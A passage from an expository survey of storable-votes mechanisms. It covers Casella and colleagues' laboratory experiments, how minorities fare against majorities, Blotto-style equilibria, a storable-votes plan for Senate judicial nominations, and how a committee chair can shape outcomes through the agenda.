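To see whether people could achieve these gains, Casella and colleagues ran 13 main laboratory sessions with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on a series of two or three proposals. They had one regular vote for each proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Before each vote, a computer gave every student a valuation between −100 and 100, excluding zero, with all values equally likely. Whenever a decision went their way, students earned money in proportion to the absolute value of their valuation. The computer formed new groups after each series. Nearly all sessions had 30 rounds.

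The researchers measured results as a share of the available surplus. On this scale, 100 percent is the first best, and 0 percent is what members would earn if a coin toss settled every decision on which they disagreed. Majority rule scores 0 percent in groups of two, because two members either agree or tie.

| Members | Proposals | Majority rule, predicted | Storable votes, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
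| 2 | 2 | 0% | 37% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 85.7% | 80.4%, 82.6% or 85.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 80.8% | 86.1% |

The valuations in each session differed from the theoretical average, so Casella and colleagues compared each session's earnings with what equilibrium play would have earned with the same valuations. In the best-fitting line through the sessions, the realised share equals 3.4 percentage points plus 0.92 times the predicted share. A predicted share of 37 percent corresponds to a realised 37 percent, and a predicted 86 percent to a realised 82 or 83 percent. The line's difference from a perfect match is not statistically significant, and the line accounts for 97.5 percent of the variation between sessions.

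Much of this close fit comes from the large gap between groups of two and larger groups. The predictions for groups of three and six all lie between 80 and 87 percent, so they are a weaker test. Even so, the differences from majority rule went in the predicted direction. Surplus rose by an average of 38 percent in groups of two and 4 percent in groups of six, and fell by an average of 3 percent in groups of three. One of the four sessions with groups of three did better than majority rule, and the other three did worse.

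The choice of scale also makes the gain for two members look large. With two proposals, total earnings are predicted to rise only from 90 to 93.7 percent of the first best. No session used majority rule; the researchers calculated what it would have produced if each student had cast one vote per proposal with the same valuations.

The experimenters assigned the valuations, so they could calculate the first best exactly. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether real committee members know how strongly they feel, or whether one member's intensity is comparable with another's. The computer cast each student's votes on the side that her valuation favoured, so nobody could vote insincerely. It also cast all remaining votes on the final proposal, so in each round of the two-proposal sessions a student chose only how many votes to cast on the first proposal. Valuations were independent,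 new groups formed after every series, and students could not talk to one another. The results therefore do not show how storable votes would work among colleagues who know one another's views, make deals or keep disagreeing along the same lines.

### Why the wrong cutpoints did little harm

Students' earnings were close to the predictions although most of their cutpoints were not. In the two-proposal sessions, the median student switched from one vote to two, and from two to three, at these intensities:

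| Members | Caltech | UCLA | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 and 68; 38 and 58 | 37 and 62 | 50 and 50 |
| 3 | 36 and 70 | 38 and 73 | 35 and 67 |
| 6 | 32 and 66 | 30 and 65 | 45 and 55 |

(Caltech held two sessions with groups of two. For groups of three, the table shows the equilibrium closest to the students' choices.)

Students used much the same cutpoints whatever the size of their group, roughly dividing the range of intensities into thirds. The good match for groups of three therefore looks like a coincidence. The cutpoints changed little with experience. In groups of two, the medians were 33 and 61 in the first ten rounds and 36 and 63 in the rest.

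Mistakes of this kind reduce a member's payoff only slightly. Suppose one member of a two-person group plays the equilibrium strategy, and the other casts two votes whenever her intensity is in the middle third of the range. Each additional vote the second member casts at intensity v changes her expected payoff by (v − 1/2)/8, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to zero near the middle of the range. Averaged over all intensities, her rule of thumb lowers her expected payoff by 1/288, one-ninth of the 1/32 that she would gain over majority rule by playing the equilibrium strategy.

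Her mistake also benefits the other member, so two members who both use the rule of thumb do better than they would in equilibrium. Casella and colleagues found that 25 of the 36 students in two-member, two-proposal groups used cutpoints that, against the others' average strategy, would earn them more than the equilibrium payoff.

Earnings still depended on how students cast their votes. In simulations that chose the number of votes at random, earnings were lower for every group size and number of proposals. The gains came from casting more votes when intensity was higher, which students nearly always did. Students also considered how many decisions were left. In groups of two with three bonus votes, they were much more willing to cast three or four votes on the first proposal when there were two proposals than when there were three.

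Larger mistakes were less common than small ones. Casella and colleagues tested a model in which people choose an option less often the more they would lose by choosing it, and expect others to do the same. This model fitted the two-proposal data much better than one in which people play the equilibrium strategy except for random mistakes.

In the three-proposal sessions, some students reached the second proposal with two or three bonus votes while their only opponent had none. These students could guarantee winning both remaining decisions by using at least one bonus vote on each. In 8 of 34 cases the student did not, but in half of those the student's preference intensity was below 10 out of 100.

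A single bonus vote makes the choice easier. Casella later tested this version on students at New York University, who saw all three of their valuations before voting. When the computer set the order of proposals, they put the bonus vote on their top priority in 92 percent of rounds.

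## What happens to majorities and minorities when votes can be stored?

In the committees described so far, each member was equally likely to be on either side of a proposal, so nobody expected to keep losing. A systematic minority loses every time under majority rule. It cannot change this by making deals, because majority members who already win every vote have no reason to make one. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella and colleagues find that storing votes lets the minority win some of the time, usually reducing the total payoff only slightly and sometimes increasing it.

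### Two groups that always disagree

In their model, a committee has a majority of M members and a minority of m. Everyone knows that the two groups disagree on every proposal, but neither group knows how strongly the other feels about the current one. Intensities range from 0 to 1, have the same distribution in both groups and are independent across proposals. Members have regular and bonus votes, and the committee decides proposals one at a time.

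Casella and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, members of a group share an intensity of preference on each proposal, like a disciplined party that has agreed on its priorities. In the second, members still take the same side, but their intensities are independent, so they disagree about which proposals matter most.

A group whose members share the same intensities can act as one player. If the members divide their votes so that the group's total is the best reply to the other group's total, no member can gain by changing her own votes, because she would move the group away from that best total and her payoff is the same as every other member's. An equilibrium between two imaginary players, one holding all the majority's votes and the other all the minority's, is therefore also an equilibrium among the individual members. The reverse does not hold, because members who act separately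 can end up with a poor total that none of them could improve alone.

### When the minority wins

Suppose a majority of three members faces a minority of two over two proposals. Each member has two bonus votes, and intensities are uniformly distributed. The majority has 12 votes in total and the minority has 8. If the members of each group share the same intensity, there is an equilibrium in which the minority casts two votes on the first proposal when its intensity is below 1/2 and six when it is above. The majority casts five or seven. Both groups use their remaining votes on the second proposal.

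| Feelings about the first proposal | First vote, minority v majority | Second vote, minority v majority | Minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 2 v 5 | 6 v 7 | Neither |
| Minority strong, majority weak | 6 v 5 | 2 v 7 | First |
| Minority weak, majority strong | 2 v 7 | 6 v 5 | Second |
| Both strong | 6 v 7 | 2 v 5 | Neither |

The four rows are equally likely, so the minority wins a quarter of all proposals. When it wins the first proposal, its intensity averages 3/4 and the majority's averages 1/4. The two minority members gain a total of 1.5, and the three majority members lose a total of 0.75. When the minority wins the second proposal, both intensities average 1/2, because the votes depend on how members felt about the first. The minority then gains 1 and the majority loses 1.5. Overall, the total payoff still rises slightly, from 3 to 3.06.

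If members' intensities are independent, there is an equilibrium in which each member casts one vote on the first proposal if her intensity is below 1/2 and three if it is above. The minority wins that vote only if it has more members with intensities above 1/2 than the majority has. Its chance of winning is 3/16, or 19 percent, on each proposal.

| Groups and intensities | Proposals the minority wins | Minority member's payoff, relative to a majority member's | Surplus, storable votes | Surplus, majority rule |
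|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 2, shared | 25% | 38.5% | 60% | 53% |
| 3 v 2, independent | 19% | 26% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 v 4, independent | 25% | 36% | 61% | 62% |

(As before, surplus runs from 0 for coin tosses to 100 percent for the first best.)

Minority wins therefore raise the total payoff when members of the same group share their intensities, and lower it slightly in these small committees when they do not. In very large groups, the average of independent intensities is the same on both sides. Casella and colleagues conclude that in large populations, efficiency justifies protecting a minority only if its members share priorities.

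A minority can also be too small to win. In this two-proposal game with shared intensities, a majority of M members can cast 2M votes on each proposal, while a minority of m members can cast at most 3m on one. Three members against two is the limiting case, with six votes on each side. A majority of four against two would win both proposals, because it could cast eight votes on each and the minority could cast at most six. If intensities are independent, the majority cannot coordinate in this way, and a minority has some chance as long as it is more than a third of the majority's size.

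Even a minority large enough to win sometimes may never win if all members expect the others to spread their votes evenly. For example, three members would outvote two by six votes to four on each proposal, and a minority member who moved one bonus vote to a proposal would only narrow that margin to six to five. With two proposals, this equilibrium exists however many bonus votes members have. A longer agenda can rule it out, because with more proposals than majority members and enough bonus votes, a single minority member can always find a proposal where adding all her bonus votes might change the result. When three members face two, four proposals and four bonus votes are enough to guarantee that the minority wins sometimes in every equilibrium.

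### Testing the model with students

Casella and colleagues tested the two-proposal version in 11 sessions with 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. One session used groups of five and four, and the rest used three and two or their equivalent. Each student stayed in either the majority or the minority throughout a session, but the computer reshuffled the committees after every pair of proposals. In some sessions with shared intensities, group members could exchange messages before voting. In others, a single student cast all of a group's votes.

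With shared intensities, the minority won 22 to 26 percent of the time, and its members earned 32 to 44 percent as much from the votes as majority members did. With independent intensities, the minority won about 15 percent of the time in committees of five and about 23 percent in committees of nine. On average, win rates were within 3 percentage points of those that equilibrium play would have produced with the same valuations.

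Total payoffs fit the theory less well. With independent intensities, students earned 10 percentage points less of the surplus than majority rule would have given them, close to the predicted loss of 9. With shared intensities, they earned 2 points more, less than the predicted gain of 7. The shortfall came from the sessions in which groups could coordinate. In one UCLA session where each student voted for a whole group, many chose almost at random. Casella and colleagues suggest that these students may have had too many options, with five or seven possible numbers of votes instead of three.

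Most students cast more votes when they felt more strongly. Majority members split their bonus votes between the proposals more often than minority members did, and they had less to lose by doing so. Always splitting them would reduce a majority member's expected payoff by 4 percent with independent intensities and 8 percent with shared ones. For a minority member, the losses would be 15 and 50 percent.

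### When everyone knows the priorities

Members of these committees knew which side the other group was on, but not what it cared about most. In the five-member example, everybody knows both. Suppose all three proposals are on one ballot and each member has three votes to spread over them as she likes. The majority then has nine votes and the minority six.

Suppose each group acts as one player, and the majority has nine votes and the minority six to spread over three proposals. If the majority can foresee how the minority will split its votes, it can win every proposal by casting one more vote than the minority on each, which takes all nine of its votes. Against a minority that casts 0, 1 and 5, for example, it would cast 1, 2 and 6. But if the minority can foresee the majority's split, it can always win at least one proposal, because the majority must cast three votes or fewer on at least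 one of them and the minority can cast four there.

There is therefore no equilibrium in pure strategies, which here are fixed splits chosen without randomising. If the minority wins or ties on any proposal, the majority would want to change its split, and if the minority wins nothing, the minority would want to change its own.

Games like this are called Colonel Blotto games, after a problem that the mathematician Émile Borel posed in 1921. Two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. A commander who knew the enemy's plan could exploit it, so each has to be unpredictable.

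If all three proposals are equally important, the majority can randomise by casting 1, 3 and 5 votes in random order. Each vote the minority casts on a proposal then adds 1/6 to its chance of winning, so two votes win with probability 1/3 and four with probability 2/3. However the minority splits its six votes, it wins one proposal on average. The minority can guarantee the same average by casting 0, 1 and 5 votes two-thirds of the time and 0, 3 and 3 otherwise, again in random order.

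This plan would no longer be stable with the intensities in the example. If the majority cast 1, 3 and 5 votes at random across the proposals, the opponents would put all six of their votes on proposal 3 and be sure of winning it. The majority would then want to put seven votes there.

If each group keeps its priorities private, it may not need to randomise. *Storable Votes and Judicial Nominations in the U.S. Senate* (Casella, Turban and Wawro, 2014) gives an example with three members against two, two proposals and two votes per member. Members of a group have the same intensities of preference, and ties go to the majority. In equilibrium, the majority casts four votes on its top priority and two on the other proposal, while the minority casts all four of its votes on its own top priority. The minority wins that proposal whenever the majority's top priority is the other one, which is half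 the time. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, the committee reaches 85 percent, compared with 77 percent under majority rule.

### Majorities that fail to coordinate

In *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) study a version of the Blotto game in which each "lieutenant" decides separately, as committee members do, instead of one commander controlling the whole army. All issues are equally important, and members have as many votes as there are issues.

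When members act separately, equilibria in pure strategies become possible, because one member often has too few votes to change a result. In the five-member example, suppose the opponents put all six of their votes on proposal 3, and the supporters put four on proposal 1 and five on proposal 2. A supporter who moved all three of her votes to proposal 3 would still lose it six to three, and an opponent who moved all three of hers to proposal 1 would lose it four to three. No member can gain by moving votes alone, and the committee reaches the first best of 21 points.

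The same reasoning also supports a much worse equilibrium, in which the opponents concentrate their votes on proposal 1 and the supporters divide theirs between proposals 2 and 3. The committee then rejects the proposal that its supporters want most and its opponents mind least. The total is 11 points, compared with 18 under majority rule.

Members of a majority who fail to coordinate can lose most of the issues. In an example from Casella, Laslier and Macé, a majority of five faces a minority of four over three issues, and each member has three votes. The minority puts six votes on each of two issues, and the majority puts all 15 of its votes on the third. No majority member can overturn a six-vote lead alone, so the minority wins two of the three issues. If the majority had coordinated, it could have won all three by casting seven votes on each of the minority's two issues and one on the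 third. Casella, Laslier and Macé doubt that such equilibria are common, because they require a great deal of coordination within and between the groups and give members only a weak incentive not to change their votes.

*Private Blotto* (2023) analyses a related game in which agents act alone and items differ in value. If there are more agents than items and the median agent on each item determines its result, a stable arrangement exists in all but a few cases. But agents may be spread very unevenly over the items, and stability would be harder to achieve if they could coordinate.

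Under storable votes, an uncoordinated majority cannot always defeat a minority of nearly its own size. If the majority has fewer members than the minority's size plus the number of issues, the minority sometimes wins in every equilibrium. The five-member committee meets this condition, since its majority of three is smaller than the sum of two minority members and three issues. The proof assumes only that the minority places some value on every win, so it also covers the unequal intensities in the example.

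Casella and colleagues tested this version in 2015 with 135 Columbia University students. Each student had four votes to spread over four equally valuable issues, and the opposing groups had one and two members, two and three, or two and four. They played ten rounds in silence, then ten in which they could chat with their own group before voting.

The researchers' benchmark for the silent rounds was an equilibrium in which majority members cast one vote on every issue. Minority members concentrate their votes on two issues chosen at random, or on one if they are outnumbered four to two. The minority should then win a quarter of the issues at all three group sizes. For the rounds with chat, the benchmark treats each side as a single player. The minority should then win a third of the issues when it is outnumbered three to two, and a quarter at the other two group sizes.

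The minority won between 24 and 33 percent of the issues. Nearly all minority members saw that they had to concentrate their votes, and they rarely covered more than two issues. Majority members were less consistent. Some spread their votes as the theory recommends, while others tried to guess which issues the minority would target. In one chat, majority members agreed to put three votes on every issue. One of them said the minority was not smart enough to put four votes on each of two issues, but the minority did this and won both.

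Poor coordination left the majority most vulnerable when three voters faced two without chat. The majority lost a third of the issues in those rounds instead of the predicted quarter, although the difference is not statistically significant. The minority could have won more than 40 percent if it had taken full advantage of how the majority voted. Chat helped majorities coordinate, but the minority's success rate barely changed. Pairs facing a single opponent put two votes on every issue in 65 percent of rounds with chat, compared with 13 percent without it.

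Casella and colleagues calculated that the minority would still have won between 16 and 28 percent of the time if the majority had made the best possible reply to the minority's overall voting pattern. The minority's wins therefore did not depend on the majority's mistakes. Every issue was worth the same to every student, so each of these wins lowered the total payoff. The researchers justify them on grounds of fairness, giving more weight to gains for members who would otherwise get nothing.

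### Student elections

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, studied voters' real preferences, whereas laboratory studies assign preferences to participants. They surveyed students who had just voted in 2006 elections at two of Columbia's schools, asking them to rate from 1 to 10 how much they cared about each two-way contest and to say where they would have cast one bonus vote. They received 276 usable responses from the School of General Studies, which had three such contests, and 502 from Columbia College, which had four. The bonus vote was hypothetical, and the organisers did not allow any change to the real elections.

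In General Studies, 89 percent of respondents cast their bonus vote in a contest they had given their highest score, as did 81 percent in the College. The bonus votes would not have changed the winner of any contest in either sample. The closest example of an intense minority was in the College's contest for Academic Affairs representative. The leading candidate had 230 supporters with an average score of 4.9, and the trailing candidate had 195 with an average of 6.1. The trailing candidate received more bonus votes, 38 against 30, but would still have lost by 233 to 260.

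Two sets of elections are too few to judge a voting rule, so Casella and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each set of responses and recalculated the results under four assumptions about how students use the bonus vote. In the College, the minority won at least one contest in 11 to 29 percent of these electorates, depending on the assumption. When it did, total welfare rose in 86 to 96 percent of cases, and payoffs were usually more equal.

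In General Studies, the minority won at least one contest in 14 to 16 percent of the simulated electorates, but the benefits were doubtful. Welfare rose in at most 72 percent of those cases, and under one assumption it fell on average. The contests that the bonus vote affected were close, and both sides felt about equally strongly, so there was little difference in intensity for it to register.

These results rely on treating a score of 8 as worth twice a score of 4. The respondents also abstained less than other voters and were not told to imagine that everyone else had a bonus vote too. Most students seem to have known little about how the others would vote. About half of those who predicted the winner of the General Studies presidential race got it wrong. A Blotto game, in which each side tries to anticipate where the other will concentrate its votes, is less likely to arise in an electorate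 like this than in a committee whose members know one another's priorities.

### A proposal for the US Senate

Party groups in a legislature are much closer to the theory's systematic majorities and minorities. In November 2013, the majority in the US Senate ended the minority's power to block most judicial nominations by filibuster, a tactic that prevents a final vote. Casella, Turban and Wawro proposed storable votes as a way to restore some of that power.

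Under their plan, the Senate would consider nominees in batches, for example five appeals-court judges twice a year. Each senator would have as many votes as there were nominees and could cast several of them for or against a single nominee. Senators would vote on each nominee in turn, but their votes would stay private until the end. The Senate could not reconsider a rejected nominee.

The researchers simulated a Senate split 55 to 45 voting on five nominees. Finding each senator's best strategy would have been too complicated, so they had all members of a party follow one of seven rules of thumb, such as casting one vote on every nominee or all five votes on the most important one. Each party used the rule that served it best, given the other party's rule. The results depended on how much senators agreed about which nominations mattered most.

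| Agreement on priorities | Correlation within parties | Correlation between parties | Nominees blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Within parties only | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| More within than between parties | 0.5 | 0.3 | 35% |
| Equal within and between parties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

Casella and colleagues consider the third row the most realistic. In that row, the minority's success rate would rise to 47 percent if it had 49 seats. With 45 seats, it would fall to 20 percent if a president from the majority party could choose the nominees strategically. Storable votes produced higher total welfare than majority rule in most of the simulations with a within-party correlation of 0.5. The exception was when priorities were almost as similar between the parties as within them, so the majority cared about the nominations it lost.

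These figures come from simulations in which every majority senator favoured every nominee and every minority senator opposed them all. Unlike a large enough minority under cumulative voting, the Senate minority would have no guarantee of success, because the majority could always respond by casting more votes on the same nominee.

### Disciplined blocs and extremists

The Senate simulations support the objection that storable votes reward disciplined blocs. Agreement within the parties raises the minority's success from 18 to 40 percent, and Casella and colleagues note that party pressure would have the same effect as genuine agreement. A minority whose members disagree about what matters, or are free to follow their own judgement, has much less success. Leaders therefore have a reason to tell members where to put their votes. If members follow orders, their votes reflect the leaders' priorities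 instead of their own.

Storable votes help extremists, who feel strongly about every issue, less than they help groups that care about only one. Because everyone gets the same number of votes, extremists must still choose which issues to use them on. A single-issue group can withdraw votes from other issues without giving up anything it cares about.

The usual reply is that a majority that cares enough can overrule the minority, since it has more votes. In the two-proposal equilibrium with shared intensities, a minority that feels strongly about the first proposal always loses if the majority feels strongly too. A single-issue group is also predictable. Suppose the two opponents in the five-member example cared only about proposal 3 and put all six of their votes there. The supporters could win all three proposals by casting seven votes on proposal 3 and one on each of the others. The opponents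 would gain nothing by moving votes to the two weakly defended proposals, because they don't care about them.

This defence requires the majority to coordinate as well as the minority does. If each supporter spread her votes evenly, the supporters would lose proposal 3 by six votes to three, and none of them could save it alone. The loss would be small, because they care least about that proposal. If the opponents cared only about proposal 1, the supporters would have more to lose but would need less coordination. Proposal 1 is their top priority, so each of them already has a reason to concentrate her votes there, and seven of their nine votes would be enough to win.

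## Can whoever sets the agenda exploit storable votes?

So far we have assumed that nobody on the committee controls which proposals come up or in what order, but in many real committees the chair does. Under majority rule, the order of unrelated proposals makes no difference, because a vote on one has no effect on the next. The order can matter when votes carry over. When Casella first proposed storable votes, she worried that a chair might exhaust opponents' votes before calling the decision the chair cared about most. But she also saw that the other members could save votes in response, which might cancel the chair's advantage.

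In the five-member example, suppose each member has one full-value bonus vote. A chair who wanted proposal 3 above all could call proposal 2 first and hope that the two opponents use their bonus votes on it. This works only if the opponents don't know that proposal 3 is coming. If they do, they will save their bonus votes for proposal 3, because they care about it more.

A chair has far more power when each proposal builds on the last. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who proposes successive changes to the same policy. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, the chair gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, even though the voters are sophisticated. When proposals are unrelated, she can gain only by influencing how the others use their votes.

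### An order that reveals the chair's priorities

Casella's 2011 model, in which each member has a single bonus vote, also covers a chair with one power, the choice of order:

1. The committee has a fixed list of proposals. Each member knows her own valuations but nobody else's.
2. The chair, who is also a member, announces the order of the votes and cannot change it later.
3. The committee votes on the proposals in turn. After each vote, everyone can see who still has a bonus vote.

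The chair loses nothing by making the announcement, and it does not restrict how she uses her own bonus vote, so economists call it cheap talk. It matters only if the others draw conclusions from it, and there is always an equilibrium in which they do not. In that equilibrium, the chair chooses the order at random, everyone puts their bonus vote on their own top priority, and the results are the same as if the chair had no control.

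In other equilibria, members can infer the chair's top priority from the order of the proposals. Suppose that three members vote on two proposals, intensities are uniformly distributed, and everyone knows that the chair puts her top priority first and uses her bonus vote there. Each of the other two members must decide where to use hers. For either of them, let q be the probability that the other uses her bonus vote on the first proposal.

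- On the first proposal, a bonus vote raises a member's chance of success by 1/8 if the remaining member casts only a regular vote there, and by nothing otherwise. The average gain is (1 − q)/8.
- On the second proposal, it raises her chance by 1/8 in either case.

She therefore chooses the first proposal only if her intensity on it is at least 1/(1 − q) times her intensity on the second. In equilibrium, q is 1/3, so this minimum ratio is 3/2.

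The others therefore tend to avoid using their bonus votes on the chair's favourite proposal, and her chance of winning it rises from 78 to 81 percent. If a member's payoff is her intensity whenever she gets her way, the chair's expected payoff rises by 2.5 percent, from 0.75 to 0.769. Each other member's expected payoff falls by 1.5 percent, to 0.738, and the committee's total falls by 0.2 percent. The chair would gain as much if everyone knew that her top priority came second. In both cases, she benefits by letting the others know where she will use her bonus vote, not by tricking them into wasting theirs.

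With more than two proposals, how much the order reveals about the chair's priorities can vary. In committees of three or four members, there are equilibria in which the chair puts a known number of her least important proposals first and arranges the rest at random. The more she reveals, the less the others compete for her top priority, but the more they compete for the proposals she cares less about, so revealing everything is not always best for her. In one case with three members and ten proposals, she does best when the others know only that her top priority is one of the last two.

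The chair never does worse in these equilibria than with a random order. The other members may gain or lose, because they compete less with the chair but more with one another. In Casella's calculations for committees of three and four with uniform intensities, the total payoff changes by at most about 0.2 percent.

### Chairs in the laboratory

Casella's students at New York University voted on three proposals in groups of three or four. In six of the nine sessions, with 76 students in total, group members took turns as chair, who set the order of the proposals. Groups stayed together in these sessions so that members could learn how each chair behaved.

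The table shows the predicted share of the available surplus. A share of 0 percent is now what the committee would get by tossing a coin on every proposal, including those on which everyone agrees.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 92.3% | 80.4% |
| Bonus vote, order reveals nothing | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Bonus vote, order reveals the chair's top priority | 91.7% | 90.9% |
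| Chair's expected advantage over other members when the order reveals her top priority | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Most students ignored the order. When a student was chair, the group's members still put their bonus votes on their own top priorities in 90 percent of rounds. Chairs put their top priority first 39 percent of the time, second 19 percent and third 42 percent. About 40 percent of chairs always put it in the same position, which could have served as a signal. After these chairs had two rounds to establish the pattern, the other members made 27 choices that could show whether they were responding to it, and in 22 of those they voted as if the order didn't matter.

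Total earnings were close to the predictions of all the equilibria. Groups of four clearly did better than they would have under majority rule, and groups of three did about the same or slightly worse. In groups of four, chairs did 0.4 to 0.6 percent better, relative to the other members, than they would have under equilibrium play or majority rule. In groups of three, they did slightly worse than under majority rule. All these differences were below 1 percent.

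The experiment is good evidence that control of the order alone does little harm when members know the full list. It is weaker evidence about whether a chair can gain by getting opponents to use up their bonus votes, because the chair had to announce the whole order before anyone voted. A chair who could wait until her opponents had used those votes would have more influence. Casella expects the effect to remain small in that case too, but she analyses only a few of the possible equilibria. She leaves control over the content of the agenda to future work.

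### Adding a threat

A chair who can add proposals can force her opponents to use their bonus votes instead of waiting for them to waste them. In the five-member example with one bonus vote each, the opponents use theirs to defeat proposal 3 by four votes to three. Suppose a chair from the majority adds proposal 4, from which each opponent would lose 9 and each supporter would gain only 0.5. The supporters' regular votes would be enough to pass it, so the opponents have to move their bonus votes from proposal 3 to proposal 4.

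| Proposal | Votes in favour | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Passes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Fails |

The supporters win all three original proposals, as under majority rule, and lose only proposal 4, which they hardly wanted. If everyone had a second bonus vote, the opponents could block both proposals 3 and 4, provided the supporters used their own bonus votes on proposals 1 and 2.

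Abram Demski described a similar tactic in a 2021 forum post, *Voting-like mechanisms which address size of preferences*. One party repeatedly introduces a bill to exterminate the other. The threatened party cannot tell how many votes the bill will receive, so it has to cast many votes against it each time. Demski offers this as an example and does not work out how both parties would best respond. A reader raised the same objection to *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism*, which deducts votes only from the winning side. Its author replied that a majority with unlimited control of the agenda could carry out such a threat anyway, and that his model assumes the agenda is set from outside. He is right that majority rule would protect the minority no better, since proposal 4 would pass under it too. But under storable votes, a threatening bill can use up the minority's votes even if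 it never passes.

Casella and colleagues tested a related tactic in simulations of the Senate. They let the president choose a slate of five nominees, each likely to provoke strong, weak or unpredictable feelings in each party, and compared all 1,287 possible slates. The best slate for a president from the majority party had four nominees whom the majority strongly supported and the minority only mildly opposed. The fifth was a decoy whom the minority strongly opposed and the majority cared little about. The minority always blocked the decoy, and the Senate always confirmed the other four. A president from the minority party did best with two decoys and got the other three nominees confirmed.

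Decoys work only if the opposition dislikes them more than the other nominees, so a president who uses them has a reason to make the rest of the slate acceptable. Under storable votes, the majority president's best slate produced 96 percent of the maximum total welfare. A slate of five nominees whom the majority strongly supported and the minority strongly opposed produced 59 percent. Under majority rule, a president could get all five of those divisive nominees confirmed, which would produce 63.5 percent.

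Each decoy also takes up one of five places, so the president gets one fewer judge. The chair gave up almost nothing by including Proposal 4, because she could add it to the list without removing another proposal. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about a committee whose chair can add as many proposals as she likes.

### Splitting and bundling

The chair can also change how proposals are grouped. Suppose she combines proposals 1 and 3 into a single bill. Each supporter values the bill at 3 + 1 = 4, and each opponent opposes it with intensity 1 + 3 = 4. The bill is everyone's top priority, so all five members put their bonus votes on it and it passes by six votes to four. Proposal 2 passes by three votes to two. The opponents again lose everything, because they can no longer show that they care much more about one part of the bill than the other.

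Bundling can also help both sides. In one of Demski's examples, a legislature has two equal parties, and each party wants a bill that the other mildly opposes. Each bill fails on its own in a tied vote, but a combined bill would leave everyone better off.

A commenter on that post argued that a group could exploit any vote budget by splitting its own wishes into many small issues and gathering the other side's into a few large ones. In the five-member example, splitting backfires. If the chair divides proposal 3 into two equal halves, each half is worth 1.5 to an opponent, less than proposal 2. The opponents therefore move their bonus votes to proposal 2 and defeat it. The supporters win both halves of proposal 3 but lose proposal 2, which they value more, and their total falls from 15 to 12.

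Splitting would work better against opponents who cared only about proposal 3. With two bonus votes between them, they could block one half or force a tie on each, so on average half of the proposal would pass. These examples show that the chair can gain, but they assume each member puts her bonus vote on her top priority. A full model would have to let members anticipate one another's choices.

### Ending the series early

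A saved vote is worthless if the next meeting never takes place. Suppose two members have uniformly distributed intensities under the original rule, and one of them, the chair, secretly plans to cancel the second meeting. She casts her vote at the first meeting however little she cares. The other member expects a second meeting and saves her vote half the time. The chair's expected payoff from the one decision they take is then 0.438, and the other member's is 0.344. Both would be 0.375 under majority rule.

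The chair's advantage comes from knowing something the other member does not. If both know that the second meeting will be cancelled with probability c, a saved vote loses value just as it does when members discount the future. The cutpoint falls from 1/2 to (1 − c)/2, so members save votes less often. Casella's model fixes the number of meetings in advance, so it does not cover a chair who can end the series at will.

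### Rules that limit the chair

A committee can prevent some of these tactics by fixing its list of decisions before anyone votes. The Senate plan by Casella and colleagues would give senators a separate stock of votes for each slate, so no votes would carry over to be drained or cancelled later. Because a defeated nominee could not return, the president could not make the opposition spend votes on the same person twice. But someone still has to write the list, and if a Senate committee controlled by the majority party could refuse a slate, a president from the minority party might have to accept two confirmations out of five instead of three.

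A fixed list suits judicial vacancies better than monetary policy, because a central bank cannot know a year ahead which decisions it will face. It could still fix the number and dates of its meetings, but it would also need to decide whether extra meetings bring extra votes. *Perpetual Voting* (2021), which compares rules for repeated decisions, examines whether adding decisions on which everyone agrees can change the other results. Adding them can change the results if members take turns deciding alone, because each uncontroversial decision uses up somebody's turn. It could also change them under Casella's original rule, because each extra meeting gives every member another vote to save.

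Expiry dates would limit how many votes a member could build up, and so how much she could lose if the series ended early. Casella suggests expiry to make an endless series easier to analyse, but does not work out its effects. Members would probably use votes about to expire on decisions they hardly cared about, as they do at the last meeting of a fixed series. A chair could also delay a decision until her opponents' votes had expired.

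The ban on borrowing limits how much damage a threat can do, since a frightened member can spend only the votes she already has. But it does not help a member who has used up her votes before the decision she cares about most comes up.

If saved votes stay with the seat, the choice of a new member can become a contest over those votes. In a committee of three, a newcomer who inherited three votes could outvote two colleagues with one each. A reader of *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism* asked whether this would make a seat unusually valuable if its holder had often lost. If saved votes instead disappear when a member leaves, she has an incentive to use them all before she goes, and her successor starts with fewer votes than the others. The scheme's author would share out the votes of members who had died and give newcomers a share of the votes that the winning side gives up after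 each decision. Casella lists overlapping fixed terms among the extensions still to be studied.

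## Do other vote budgets reveal intensity better?

Under storable votes, a member who adds a vote to one decision has one vote fewer for the others, and she pays this price whether she wins or loses. Other schemes set the price differently:

| Scheme | What extra influence costs | When a member pays |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative voting | One vote on another proposal on the same ballot | Always |
| Quotas on reports | One of a limited number of strong claims | Always |
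| Quadratic voting | The square of the number of votes | Always |
| Pay-as-you-win | One vote for each vote cast | Only if her side wins |

The amount of budget each vote uses determines how much the votes reveal about strength of preference. Under some rules, a member who cares twice as much about a proposal has a reason to cast twice as many votes on it, while under others she does best to put her whole budget on one proposal.

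### One budget for one ballot

*Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) gives each member a fixed number of votes to spread over a list of proposals that the committee decides all at once. Unlike the bonus-vote schemes, it reserves no regular votes, so a member can give a proposal no votes. The option with more votes wins. If the votes are tied, the side with more members wins, and if that is tied too, the committee tosses a coin.

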